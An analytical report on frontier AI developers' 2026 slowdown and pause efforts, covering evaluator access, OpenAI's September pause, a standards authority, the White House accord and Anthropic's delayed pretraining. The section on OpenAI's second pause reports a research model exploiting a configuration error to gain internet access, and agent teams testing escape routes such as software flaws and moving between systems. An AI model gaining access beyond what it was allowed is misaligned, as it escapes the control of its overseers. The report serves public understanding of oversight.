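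The companies were still far from agreement when they replied to the essay. Altman agreed that AI development should be slower than it could be, and accepted that safety measures such as monitoring had significant costs. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the rules and the speed for everyone. A developer that had no say in the terms has less reason to accept them. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought a slowdown was possible in theory but considered the necessary cooperation between companies and governments highly unrealistic.

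Embedded evaluators could support a future pause by confirming that a developer had stopped training. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that such audits remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish the details of how they will work. If a developer can limit what evaluators see, it can still hide that it has resumed training.

The research organisation METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches, so at least some access began before Amodei made his promise. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. The report disclosed something outsiders would have had trouble discovering, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence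 that METR considered most informative.

The blogger thezvi concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman describe the same conflict between access and secrecy among states. At the AI companies, it arose before anyone had asked the evaluators to check a pause.

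### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, eight days after Altman agreed that development should slow down, OpenAI paused again. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune reports that OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its security and set teams of AI agents to test whether they could escape. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and ways to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

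OpenAI has since said that the pause came at "real competitive cost", but it hasn't published a figure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. OpenAI hadn't yet announced the pause, so the release wasn't a response to it, but it shows that competitors can keep releasing models when only one company pauses.

As in August, OpenAI paused training after a failure it urgently needed to fix. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, which was easy to promise while its training was still suspended.

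Outsiders could check parts of this account. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who could confirm that the flaws were real. That is evidence that some security work took place, but it doesn't show that training stopped for 11 days. OpenAI also decided alone when it was safe to restart.

### The standards authority and the White House accord

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a later report from the same outlet that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies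 had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration.

The companies modeled the proposed authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine a firm or bar it from the business. These penalties work because federal law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA and a government agency supervises it. A developer could leave a purely voluntary authority and keep selling its models. The reports don't specify the authority's enforcement powers. The planned tests also apply before release, so a developer could train a more powerful model and use it internally without breaking the rules.

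On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but not the speed of development.

The companies met government officials on 3 December to set dates. CNA (2026) reports the following deadlines from a White House statement:

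- **By 31 December 2026,** each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety. It also announces a process for controls that keep models from gaining unexpected access to other systems.
- **By 31 January 2027,** each has minimum standards for these controls in place. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

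Hiring an auditor costs far less than stopping a training run, so meeting these deadlines would reveal little about a company's willingness to pause. The audits could still make a later pause easier to check if rivals trusted the auditors. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies share one auditor. If each company hires its own instead, its rivals have to judge how strict that auditor is and how much it could see.

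### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic first disclosed its November delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, as a risk to investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its secrets and its model weights, the learned numbers needed to copy a model. Anthropic warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

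Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, almost certainly describes the same delay. Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining from November to January and would postpone it again if it still wasn't satisfied with its security and safety work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

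The transfers may be a more convincing sign of restraint than the delay. Experienced researchers are scarce, and Anthropic loses their work on capabilities while they stay in their new jobs. It may have given up less by delaying, since customers could use the computing power this freed. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

Part of the delay also served Anthropic's own interests. Even a company that cared only about profit would want to protect its weights before spending heavily on a new model that could be stolen, and better alignment might make the model easier to sell. Anthropic may well have had wider safety concerns, but a developer with poor security that was reluctant to delay could have made the same decision.

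Even METR couldn't confirm the dates, because its stay ended on 29 October, before it could see whether pretraining began in November after all. The prospectus didn't commit the company to a restart date, and Anthropic alone will decide whether its safeguards are good enough in January.

Google released a new model in mid-November, after the prospectus had revealed the delay but before Amodei's essay drew wide attention to it. The release wasn't a response to the essay, and Google almost certainly started work on the model before the prospectus appeared. By then, Anthropic probably hadn't lost many customers to the delay, because the postponed model would still have been in training. Any losses would come later, when Anthropic would otherwise have had a stronger model to sell.

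Share prices didn't clearly measure the cost either. Mynavi News reports that shares in software companies such as Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on the day the essay was published, but investors were worried by the news that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

### A two-week wait and a call for law

When Anthropic announced its delay, it also announced a trial rule. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days.

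The length of the wait makes a large difference. Suppose a developer would otherwise produce a better model every 90 days and could make no progress on the next one during the wait. A 14-day wait would stretch each cycle to 104 days and slow the developer by 13%. A 60-day wait would slow it by 40%, and a 90-day wait by half. The real effect would be smaller because the developer's researchers could keep working with the previous model. Safety research can also produce methods that improve capabilities, so an evaluator would have to judge which work the rule allows. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone will check the 14 days or record how staff use the new model.

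Amodei argues in the essay that voluntary measures aren't enough. In a passage thezvi quotes, he warns against relying on big technology companies to regulate themselves. He wants the law to require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it. Authorities could block training or release if the safeguards were inadequate. UA.News reports that he prefers such capability thresholds to a cap on the compute developers use to make models more capable.

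A law could remove the fear of pausing alone, but when the government opposes a slowdown, even a developer that doesn't want to pause might ask for one, expecting Congress to refuse. The details of a bill are better evidence of what a developer would accept. A draft that Anthropic had promoted in Congress became public in October. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to stop a model, and it would have had to show an immediate danger of damage above $1 billion, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That power is much narrower than the one Amodei described six weeks later. Anthropic promised to revise the draft's limits on state laws, but Amodei's essay doesn't name a bill or a sponsor.

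It is also unclear whether Anthropic would want a full pause if everyone joined. Amodei gives three reasons for opposing one: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. A joint pause that included China would address only the first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. thezvi would like him to say directly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all relevant parties took part. Rivals would learn more about Anthropic's willingness to pause from his answer than they did from a six-week delay, though the answer still wouldn't commit Anthropic to anything.

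### OpenAI's statement of the same day

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. It proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. OpenAI called on every frontier developer to commit to never building superintelligence in a way that gives up human control, but set no numerical threshold or penalty.

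OpenAI took one step alone by publishing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had progressed. It described the figures as competitively sensitive. Publishing them gives up some competitive advantage and gives rivals a measure they could copy. But UA.News reports that Pachocki acknowledged that developers' figures are hard to compare because they calculate perplexity differently. Greater openness also carries a danger identified by Hopenhayn and Squintani, that developers may race harder when they learn they are close to each other.

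OpenAI paused training in September 2026 without any promise that other developers would do the same. It complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether others followed comparable standards. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, and Anthropic's delay didn't begin until November, so each company held back while the other was free to continue. In early December, there was still no public sign that any developers had signed a binding agreement to pause together.
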